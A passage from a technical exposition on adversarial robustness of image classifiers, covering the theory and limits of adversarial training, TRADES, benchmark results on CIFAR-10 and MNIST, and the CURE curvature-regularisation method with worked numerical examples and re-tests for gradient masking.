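Finding such a direction requires combining the gradients. For losses that are convex in the weights, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states a version of the theorem in which the possible slopes of $\phi$ are the weighted averages of the gradients at all the maximisers. The shortest weighted average in the example is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), and moving against it gives the direction above. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, but the formula for $\phi'$ gives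 the same direction without requiring convexity.

Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as finding several adversarial examples for each image and looking for the best combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. But PGD training still gave better results on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

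Near-ties are probably not rare, even if exact ties are, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima of almost equal height in each ball. In the example, if the second point's loss starts 0.01 below the first's, a step longer than 0.005 raises the highest loss.

### When the inner search falls short

PGD often stops at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem still applies to a smaller region where that maximum is the highest point. The training step then lowers the highest loss in that region, but the theorem does not cover the rest of the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, although the training works well in practice.

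In the network with a bump on a flat surface, the ReLU that produces the bump is off at every point PGD visits, so the loss there has zero gradient with respect to the bump's weights. Adversarial training would have a low loss and leave the bump unchanged. A real network can also have a low training loss without being robust. Mądry and colleagues trained one on single-step FGSM examples, and it had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD.

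The evidence for training with several PGD steps is much better. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only three percentage points from the reported figure, and exact search on very small MNIST networks showed that adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial example about four times further away on average. These results concern particular networks, and the training procedure does not provide a certificate of robustness.

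Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the inner search reliable by changing the problem. They replaced the fixed ball with a penalty that grows with distance. With a squared ℓ2 penalty, the inner problem becomes

$$\max_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|x' - x\|_2^2.$$

If γ exceeds the largest curvature of the loss, the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. The toy image's loss, $0.2 + 2a - b + 10a^2$, has a largest curvature of 20. With γ = 40, the penalised loss is $0.2 + 2a - b - 10a^2 - 20b^2$, whose only peak is at $a = 0.1$, $b = -0.025$.

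Sinha and colleagues proved that training then approaches a point where the gradient of the penalised objective is small. Their bound on its average squared length has one term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ training steps and another, proportional to the error of the inner search, that more steps do not reduce. The theorem requires a smooth activation function, because finding the worst change is NP-hard for ReLU networks. It also requires a large γ, which limits the protection to small changes. The objective may still be high where its gradient is small, but Sinha and colleagues also give a computable upper bound on the average worst-case loss. Because this bound is on an average, it does not certify any individual image.

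Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that if a linear classifier can separate the two classes, adversarial training with bounded ℓ2 changes to the inputs converges to the linear boundary furthest from the data. It does so much faster than training on clean data.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that training may never settle if the attacker and classifier take turns responding optimally to each other. Suppose that one input value averages 0.1 for the first class and −0.1 for the second, and that ε = 0.3. If the classifier gives this value a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.2 and 0.2. A classifier fitted to the shifted images gives it a negative weight, so the attacker shifts the averages to 0.4 and −0.4, and the next fit makes the weight positive again. The robust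 choice is to ignore the value, but the process never reaches it. They also proved that the game has a unique stable solution, which is robust. Practical training changes the weights gradually instead of refitting them each round, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it, though they also saw training fail to converge in experiments.

### From training images to test images

Even a perfect inner search for adversarial examples would protect the model only within the balls around the training images. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification can require far more training data than ordinary classification, even when each class follows a simple Gaussian distribution.

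A small calculation shows why. Suppose each image has 3,072 values. Each value is +1 or −1, following a fixed pattern for the first class and the reverse pattern for the second, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The simplest linear classifier uses the values of one training image from the first class as its weights. These weights are very noisy, but the noise mostly averages out. The margin on a new image is typically 5.8 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

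An attacker who can change every input value by up to 0.5 can lower the margin by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights doesn't average out in that sum, because it makes their absolute values larger on average. The attacker succeeds on about 94% of new images. If the classifier instead uses the average of ten training images, the weights are much less noisy and the attacker almost never succeeds. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, one image can be enough for ordinary accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

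Deep networks show a related problem, which Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting in 2020. As adversarial training continues, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on test images. Rice and colleagues found that stopping near the peak improved robust test accuracy about as much as most of the refinements that other researchers had proposed since 2017.

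Recent work still finds a gap between training and test accuracy under attack. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, compared eight methods on the same network architecture and measured how far accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from training images to test images.

| Dataset | Distance limit (ℓ∞) | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
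| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2.9 points | 10.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 3.1 points | 15.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 8.7 points | 19.7 points |

The method that Luo and colleagues propose has the smallest gap in each row. It estimates how much the network relies on a picture's background and corrects for misleading backgrounds.

More training data improves robustness, as the theory predicts. When Luo and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training data, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points for all eight methods. The gap between training and test images narrowed for six methods and widened for two.

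Adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on test data when training examples are few, as Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) showed in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*. Their result concerns a class of input changes large enough for people to see, so it doesn't directly cover the usual small perturbation limits.

### Changes outside the training ball

The objective contains no term for points outside the ball. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, loses accuracy sharply just beyond that limit. They found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$ for each pixel, so they output zero for any pixel darker than a threshold. If the threshold is above 0.3, an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.3 still can't brighten a black pixel enough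 to change the filter's output.

This defence is specific to the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2, an attacker can raise 16 black pixels by 0.5 each, which is enough to cross such a threshold. Mądry and colleagues reported that the network also did quite well under ℓ2 attacks as large as 4.5, but they measured this with PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss. That gradient is zero for pixels below the threshold, so the result may partly reflect gradient masking.

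In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to one type of change necessarily reduces robustness to another. The result covers changes measured by different norms, as well as spatial changes such as small rotations and shifts. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no network trained against several types of attack matched the networks trained against each type alone. They also found gradient masking on MNIST, where training against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values) gave only about 50% robust accuracy.

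Shifting a picture by one pixel leaves it looking almost the same, but can turn a black pixel white along a sharp edge. That is a change of 255/255, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ limit, so training within the ℓ∞ ball gives no guarantee against it.

Adversarial training with a distance closer to human perception doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds of attack. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested two published networks for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. One was adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit, and the other with a limit on how much the change altered a network's internal features. Both had 0% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack with a limit of 1,200. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that limit allows an average change of two 8-bit steps per value, or a complete change to 1,200 of the 150,528 values.

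The paper suggests that the two networks fail together because attacks that limit the change in features produce patterns much like those of ℓ2 attacks. Attacks limited by ℓ1 concentrate the change on fewer values, a pattern neither network was trained on. An attack with a new name is therefore a poor test of generality if it changes images in much the same way as the training attacks.

### Blind spots

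A test image can also differ from the training images in ways that people hardly notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, changed the contrast and brightness of MNIST test images and then searched for adversarial examples around the results. With pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, they replaced each value $x$ with

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta.$$

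An α below 1 lowers the contrast and a positive β brightens the image. People can still read the digits in the new images and the network still classifies them correctly, so they are not adversarial examples. The distance limit applies to the second stage, in which the Carlini–Wagner attack starts from the new image.

Lower contrast also brings the classes closer together, so the original limit of 0.3 would exaggerate the effect. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, the attack succeeded on 75.20% of the images with a limit of 0.3, but on 15.20% when Zhang and colleagues reduced the limit by the same factor as the contrast. The table gives their results for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with the reduced limit. The last column, calculated from the other settings, shows how bright an attacker can make a background pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

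| α | β | Accuracy before attack | Limit | Attack success | Brightest background value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0.30 | 9.70% | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.27 | 15.20% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.24 | 52.30% | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.21 | 82.45% | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.27 | 82.50% | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 0.24 | 95.45% | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.21 | 99.95% | 0.51 |

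Accuracy before the attack barely changes, but the attack's success rate rises from a tenth of images to nearly all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate rises from 6.40% to 55.95% with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that adversarial training protects only the neighbourhoods of training images, and that changing the contrast moves test images into "blind spots" between them. The MNIST figures have a simpler explanation. Attack success rises in exactly the order of the last column, as one would expect if the network relies on brightness thresholds slightly above 0.3, because a grey background is already closer to the threshold. Zhang and colleagues' own measurements also fit their explanation poorly, because the changed images were hardly further from the training images than the originals were.

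Their CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence for the general claim. They left the test images unchanged and measured each one's average distance to its five nearest training images, using a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. The attack succeeded on 37.9% of the correctly classified images, and more often on those further from the training data. The pattern held whether the features came from an ordinarily trained network or an adversarially trained one. But images unlike anything in the training set may also be harder to classify even without an attack, so the correlation doesn't prove that missing training data caused the failures.

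Networks trained for provable robustness had similar blind spots on MNIST. A certificate for a test image is valid wherever that image lies, but low loss on the training images does not ensure that a new image will be certified.

### TRADES and the two kinds of error

TRADES, the main variant of adversarial training, is based on dividing a network's errors under attack into two kinds. Either the network misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly but the ball around it contains an adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network makes the first kind of error on 12.86% of the test images, and AutoAttack found the second kind on another 43.10%.

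The two terms of the TRADES loss correspond to these two kinds of error. Cross-entropy penalises errors on clean images, and the KL term, weighted by β, penalises changes in the model's answer near those images. Raising β therefore favours robustness over clean accuracy. The KL term doesn't use the label, whereas standard adversarial training penalises a wrong answer at the worst point in the ball.

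Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published TRADES network. The network misclassified 15.08% of clean images, and the attack caused it to misclassify another 31.84%. Compared with Mądry and colleagues' network, its accuracy was about two points lower on clean images and nine points higher under attack. The distance limit for TRADES was 0.031, slightly below 8/255.

Like standard adversarial training, TRADES depends on an inexact search and a limited set of training images, so it offers no stronger guarantee. Rice and colleagues' network, trained with standard adversarial training and early stopping, had about the same accuracy under AutoAttack as the TRADES network (53.42% against 53.08%), though theirs was larger.

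### How much robustness training achieves

Adversarial training greatly improves robustness. With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, but only 3.5% under twenty steps of PGD. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3%.

The results also depend on the size of the network. A narrower version reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under the same attack. Some very small networks learned nothing useful from adversarial training and assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training made them accurate. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the decision boundary, which has to go around whole balls instead of single points and so needs a more complicated network.

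Since then, the best results on CIFAR-10 have improved by about 30 points. Croce and Hein tested the first four networks below with AutoAttack. Carmon and colleagues had trained the fourth with 500,000 extra unlabelled images. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, re-tested the fifth, which is Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with attacks from AutoAttack. The last is the strongest network that Bunzel found on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026.

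| Network (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞) | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 74.1% |
| Leader in Bunzel's comparison, 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from more data and computing power. Without extra data, the eight methods in Luo and colleagues' 2026 comparison reached between 50.67% and 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the best 2020 networks also trained without extra data. Luo and colleagues' standard setting was 100 passes through 50,000 images. By contrast, Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million images from a generative model for 2,000 passes through the data, and Pang and colleagues with one million for 800 passes.

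Wang reports a higher figure, 76.4%, after replacing the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but clean accuracy fell to 91.9%. The new layer compares each image with class averages computed partly from the other images in the same batch, so the prediction for one image can depend on the rest of the batch. Wang acknowledges that this design masks gradients and tested it with a purpose-built attack, which transfers adversarial examples from two easier versions of the network, followed by Square Attack. The 76.4% figure is therefore not directly comparable with leaderboard results, and a stronger adaptive attack could lower it.

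The leading network in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, and AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for another 18.3%. The corresponding figures for Mądry and colleagues' network were 12.9% and 43.1%, so both kinds of error have fallen by at least half. How much further they can fall also depends on how many of the altered images people can still classify.

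## CURE: penalising the curvature of the loss

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points where an attack ends up. It also makes the loss much straighter on the way to those points, although its objective has no term for this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this change and suspected that it was the reason adversarial training works. To test the idea, they built CURE (curvature regularisation), which straightens the loss directly, without fitting the network to adversarial examples.

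### Adversarial fine-tuning straightens the loss

The measurements used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. After ordinary training, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the networks further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly moves an image towards a flat approximation of the decision boundary. Starting from a trained network makes it easier to attribute any change to the adversarial examples, because training from scratch changes many other things.

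They measured curvature through products of the input Hessian $H$ with a direction $z$, which take only two gradients to approximate:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}.$$

The toy image has loss $0.2 + 2a - b + 10a^2$. With $z = (1, 0)$ and $h = 0.1$, the gradient changes from (2, −1) to (4, −1), so the formula gives (20, 0), the first column of the Hessian.

The curvature profile is the list of all 3,072 eigenvalues of $H$ in order of size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged it over 100 random test images. For the original CIFAR-10 network, most eigenvalues are close to zero and only a few are large, so the loss curves sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Fine-tuning shrank the large eigenvalues so much that the plot of the new profile has an axis from −0.04 to 0.06, compared with −2 to 4 for the original network. After fine-tuning,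 cross-sections of the input space also show decision boundaries that are flatter and further from the image.

A straighter loss should make simple attacks nearly as good as elaborate ones, and it did. These are the accuracies of the two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 4/255:

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (ℓ∞) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
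| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the fine-tuned network, twenty steps of PGD lower accuracy by only four points more than a single step does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the network is more robust but an attacker needs less effort to find the errors that remain. The straightness of the loss has limits, though. The same gap was about ten points on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, at twice this distance.

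All this seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Most of the conflict disappears once steepness and straightness are separated, but the Hessian of the loss doesn't separate them. Consider a two-class linear classifier with weights $w$, trained on the log loss, which is the two-class form of cross-entropy. If it gives the correct class a probability of $p$, the only non-zero eigenvalue of its input Hessian is

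$$p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2.$$

Suppose $p = 0.9$. With a weight vector of length 1, the curvature of the loss is 0.09 and the decision boundary is 2.2 away. With a weight vector of length 10, the curvature is 9 and the boundary is 0.22 away. Both classifiers are linear, and the second has a hundred times the curvature only because it is steeper. A fall in the curvature of the loss can therefore mean that the network's scores became closer to linear, less steep, or both.

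### Bounds on the smallest change that fools the network

To explain why lower curvature might help, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied a two-class problem in which a quadratic function describes the loss around an image $x$:

$$\ell(x + r) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $x$ and $r$ is the change to the image. The network's answer flips when the loss reaches a threshold $t$. For the log loss, $t$ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss gap $c = t - \ell(x)$ is how far the loss has to rise. Let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which the theorem assumes is not negative, and $u$ its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. If $r^*$ is the shortest change, in ℓ2 length, that takes the quadratic function to the threshold, then

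$$\frac{\sqrt{\|g\|^2 + 2\nu c} - \|g\|}{\nu} \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{(g^\top u)^2 + 2\nu c} - |g^\top u|}{\nu}.$$

The lower bound comes from asking how much a change of length α could possibly achieve. The gradient term adds at most $\|g\|\alpha$, when the change points along the gradient. The Hessian term adds at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, when the change points along $u$. Even if one change could achieve both, reaching the threshold would require

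$$\|g\|\,\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2 \ge c,$$

and solving this for α gives the lower bound.

The upper bound comes from trying one particular change. Moving a distance α along $u$ or $-u$, whichever makes the gradient term positive, raises the loss by exactly $|g^\top u|\,\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$. When this increase equals $c$, the change is enough to flip the answer, so the shortest change that does so has length at most α.

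For a worked example, let the gradient have length 1 and a component of 0.5 along $u$, and let the loss gap be 1.

| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Both bounds fall as the curvature rises. Lowering the curvature from 4 to 1 certainly makes the network harder to fool in this model, because the smallest possible distance at curvature 1 (0.73) exceeds the largest possible distance at curvature 4 (0.59).

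For smaller differences in curvature the ranges overlap, and the loss with the larger top eigenvalue can even have the longer shortest fooling change. If every eigenvalue is 1, the loss curves equally in all directions and the shortest fooling change is 0.73. If the largest eigenvalue is 2 and all the others are strongly negative, the only good way to raise the loss is along $u$, and the shortest change is close to 0.78. This reversal is possible because the other 3,071 eigenvalues also affect the shortest change, and the theorem leaves them out.

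The bounds meet when the gradient points exactly along $u$. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the size of the gradient's component along $u$, as a share of the gradient's length, averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. For two random directions it would be about 0.02. With a curvature of 1 and the other values as before, the bounds are 0.73 and 1.05 for a share of 0.43, and 0.73 and 0.78 for a share of 0.90. They are therefore fairly tight for the fine-tuned network, but they apply only to the quadratic model.

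The theorem also has a simplified form:

$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\nu c^2}{\|g\|^3} \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; \frac{c}{|g^\top u|}.$$

This is easier to read but much weaker. In the worked example, its lower bound is $1 - 2\nu$, which is negative for any curvature above 0.5, and its upper bound doesn't depend on curvature.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic all the way to the decision boundary, but the log loss is not quadratic even for a linear classifier. If the classifier's weight vector has length 1 and an image has a margin of 5, the boundary is 5 away. The loss, slope and curvature at the image are all about 0.0067. Since the gradient points along the direction of curvature, the two bounds coincide, and both give 13.4 as the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. The true distance is only 5, because the slope and the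 curvature both grow as the image moves towards the boundary. The lower bound is correct for the quadratic function but does not certify the network's robustness, since that function may describe the network badly.

The same example shows that the quadratic model works worst for confident predictions. The model is built only from measurements of the loss at the image, and the log loss is nearly flat at an image the network classifies with high confidence.

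The conclusion that lower curvature brings more robustness also requires the gradient and the loss gap to stay the same, which training doesn't ensure. Suppose the curvature falls from 4 to 1, but the gradient becomes four times as long and its component along $u$ grows from 0.5 to 2. The range moves from 0.50–0.59 down to 0.24–0.45, so the network is now easier to fool, although it has a quarter of the curvature. A smaller loss gap can have a similar effect. If the gap halves while the curvature falls from 4 to 1, the new range is 0.41 to 0.62 and the benefit is no longer certain. (For the log loss the gap can never exceed 0.69, so the gap of 1 in the worked example is only an illustration.)

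Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state the condition about the other quantities and discuss the gradient separately. Their bounds also improve when the gradient is smaller, but they warn that small gradients may only hide adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks.

Finally, the theorem uses the ℓ2 norm, while their experiments use ℓ∞. They note that a bound in one norm implies a bound in the other. For CIFAR-10, however, an ℓ2 lower bound must be divided by $\sqrt{3072}$, about 55, to hold under ℓ∞, so 0.73 becomes 0.013.

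### From the whole Hessian to one gradient difference

CURE began as a penalty on every eigenvalue. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is the square of the Hessian's Frobenius norm, which is also the sum of its squared entries. It is zero only if the loss has no curvature in any direction. Computing it directly would require the whole matrix, but it equals an average over random directions $z$ with independent standard normal entries:

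$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|_2^2.$$

In the toy image, the eigenvalues are 20 and 0, so the sum of their squares is 400. For a random $z = (z_1, z_2)$, the product $Hz$ is $(20z_1, 0)$, and its average squared length is also 400.

Squaring the eigenvalues penalises negative curvature as much as positive, which isn't needed for the theorem. Negative curvature makes the loss level off as the image moves, so in the quadratic model it makes the network harder to fool. But it also makes gradient steps overshoot, and a loss that rises and falls inside the ball can hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks. Penalising both signs pushes the loss towards being linear, which lets gradient attacks work.

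Averaging over many random directions would be expensive, because each direction needs its own backward pass. Most would also be wasted, since only a few eigenvalues are large and a random direction is almost at right angles to their eigenvectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore use a single direction that they expect to have high curvature. Earlier studies had found high curvature along the gradient, and their own measurement of its alignment with the top eigenvector agreed. Because they test against ℓ∞ attacks, they take the signs of the gradient's entries and scale the result to length 1:

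$$z = \frac{\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla \ell(x))}{\|\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla \ell(x))\|_2}.$$

Using the gradient itself gave almost identical results. The penalty is the squared change in the gradient over a step of length $h$ in this direction,

$$L_r = \|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|_2^2,$$

and training minimises $\ell + \gamma L_r$, where γ sets the strength of the penalty and also absorbs a factor of $1/h^2$.

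In the toy image at $a = b = 0$, the signs of the gradient are (1, −1), so $z$ is about (0.71, −0.71). With $h = 0.1$, the step reaches (0.071, −0.071), where the gradient is (3.41, −1). The gradient changes by (1.41, 0), so the penalty is 2. Dividing by $h^2$ gives 200, half of the full 400, because the step is at 45 degrees to the direction in which the loss curves.

The released code computes the change in the gradient slightly differently, by subtracting the two losses and differentiating the difference once. A PyTorch forum user asked in *Recreating CURE curvature regularizer* whether this was a mistake, and another replied that it gives the same result because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

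CURE fine-tunes a normally trained network for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs, then held it there. They set γ to 4 for ResNet-18 and to 8 for the much wider WideResNet-28-10. The penalty needs two backward passes, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack. This count slightly understates the computation, because the weight update must also differentiate through the gradients.

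### How far the step reaches

Whether $h = 1.5$ is a tiny step or a large one depends on how the pixel values are scaled. The step has an ℓ2 length of 1.5 and changes all 3,072 values by the same amount, $1.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.027. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that pixel values run from 0 to 255. If so, each value changes by about a three-hundredth of the usual limit of 8. If the values instead run from 0 to 1, each changes by 6.9/255, which is 86% of the way to the point where FGSM would land.

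The line of released code that *Recreating CURE curvature regularizer* quotes doesn't settle the question, because the same line would work on either scale. The published curvatures favour the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of the CURE network is 0.05, towards the top of the plotted range. The theorem's upper bound is longest when the gradient has no component along $u$, and it is then

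$$\sqrt{2c/\nu} \le \sqrt{2 \times 0.69/0.05} \approx 5.3.$$

On the 0-to-255 scale, this would mean that a change with an ℓ2 length of 5.3 colour steps fools the network. Every such change lies inside the ball in which each value can move by up to eight steps, so hardly any image should survive an attack there, but more than a third survived PGD. On the 0-to-1 scale there is no conflict, because 5.3 is three times the length of the longest change in the ball. The 0-to-1 scale is therefore likely but not certain, because this argument relies on the two-class quadratic model and on curvatures averaged over images. The code might also standardise its inputs in some other way.

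On that reading, CURE compares the gradient at the image with the gradient almost at the edge of the ball, close to the point that one-step adversarial training uses. CURE penalises the change in gradient between the two points, whereas one-step training penalises the loss at the second. In the earlier one-pixel example, $L(a) = 1 + 4a - 20a^2$, FGSM overshoots the peak and lands at $a = 0.3$, where the loss is 0.4, so training on that point would do little to change the network. But the slope is 4 at the start and −8 at $a = 0.3$, so CURE's penalty is $12^2 = 144$. This difference may explain why CURE improves robustness against PGD, while the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD.

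### Accuracy under PGD

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with twenty steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. For comparison, they quoted the accuracies that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training.

| Network (CIFAR-10) | Training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| Narrow network of Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
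| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide network of Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Twenty epochs of fine-tuning thus took a network with no measurable robustness most of the way to the level of adversarial training. The smaller CURE network trails adversarial training by 7.4 points under attack but leads by 1.8 points on clean images. The larger one trails by 4.4 points under attack and 4.2 on clean images. The comparison is rough because the adversarially trained networks came from another group, which used its own architectures and training schedule.

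The results on SVHN are similar. At a limit of 12/255 and with ten steps of PGD, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 28.4% accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with CURE and 0.9% for one with ordinary training. They quote 33% for adversarial training from a paper by Buckman and colleagues. On clean images, accuracy is 91.1% with CURE, 96.3% with ordinary training and 93% with adversarial training. For CURE, they used a shorter step here, $h = 1.25$, and increased γ from 4 to 12 during training.

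The CURE paper offers two possible reasons for the method's shortfall. Adversarial training may also control features of the loss that a second-order analysis misses, or the chosen values of γ and $h$ may not have been the best. The paper does not test which reason is right.

### Did CURE mask its gradients?

A method that acts on gradients could easily produce a network whose gradients mislead attacks, a problem known as gradient masking. CURE's penalty even favours one form of it. If a network's scores are so large that the gradient of the log loss is practically zero both at the image and at the end of CURE's step, the penalty is practically zero too.

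Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made several checks on the wider CIFAR-10 network:

- With 40 or 100 steps of PGD instead of 20, accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%.
- SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs at random nearby points and needs no gradients, left accuracy at 44.5%.
- On 1,000 images, SPSA and 100 steps of PGD reached similar margins. SPSA found a clearly worse point than PGD did on only a few.

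These are good signs, since a gradient-free attack often beats PGD on a network that masks its gradients. A plot of accuracy against ε also shows more errors as ε grows, as it should, but it stops at 8/255, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would reach zero at a very large ε. The paper also points out that altered SVHN images look like the wrong class that the network assigns to them. This is weak evidence, because the broken defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere also produced meaningful-looking images.

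The checks varied the number of steps and the use of gradients, but not the choice of wrong class. Croce and Hein supplied that test in 2020, when they ran AutoAttack on two CURE networks that they had obtained from the developers. The accuracies under each of its four attacks, at 8/255, were:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.41% | 83.11% |
| Square Attack | 43.46% | 47.69% |
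| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 36.65% | 41.72% |
| FAB, nine target classes | 34.08% | 38.97% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 33.70% | 38.50% |
| All four together | 33.70% | 38.50% |

Auto-PGD on cross-entropy did no better than the original PGD attack, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had not chosen a bad step size or stopped too early. The extra errors came from aiming at each wrong class in turn, using a loss other than cross-entropy. This lowered accuracy by about three points, no more than on some adversarially trained networks, such as the one by Rice and colleagues, which lost 3.6 points. Square Attack was much weaker than the gradient attacks, which again suggests that the gradients are useful.

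CURE therefore did well in the re-test compared with many other defences. Two WideResNets in the same study had reported accuracies of 60.6% and 68.7% but scored 36.64% and 36.45% in the re-test, both below the wider CURE network.

The re-test also makes the comparison with adversarial training less favourable to CURE. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, 5.5 points more than the wide CURE network. The gap is larger for ResNet-18. Wong and colleagues trained one in 2020 with a fast form of adversarial training, and it kept 43.21%, 9.5 points more than the CURE version. It was also more accurate on clean images (83.34%).

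### What the penalty leaves uncontrolled

Even a penalty of exactly zero says little about the rest of the ball. Consider a variant of the toy image, with the loss

$$L(a,b) = 0.2 + 2a - b + 10(a+b)^2.$$

The gradient at zero is again (2, −1), so CURE steps along (1, −1). On that line $a + b$ stays at zero and the gradient doesn't change, so the penalty is zero for any step length. But the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 40 in the direction (1, 1). If each value can move by at most 0.1, FGSM goes to (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 0.5. The highest loss in the ball is 0.7, at (0.1, 0.1). PGD from the centre also ends at 0.5, and reaches 0.7 only from a random start on the right side.

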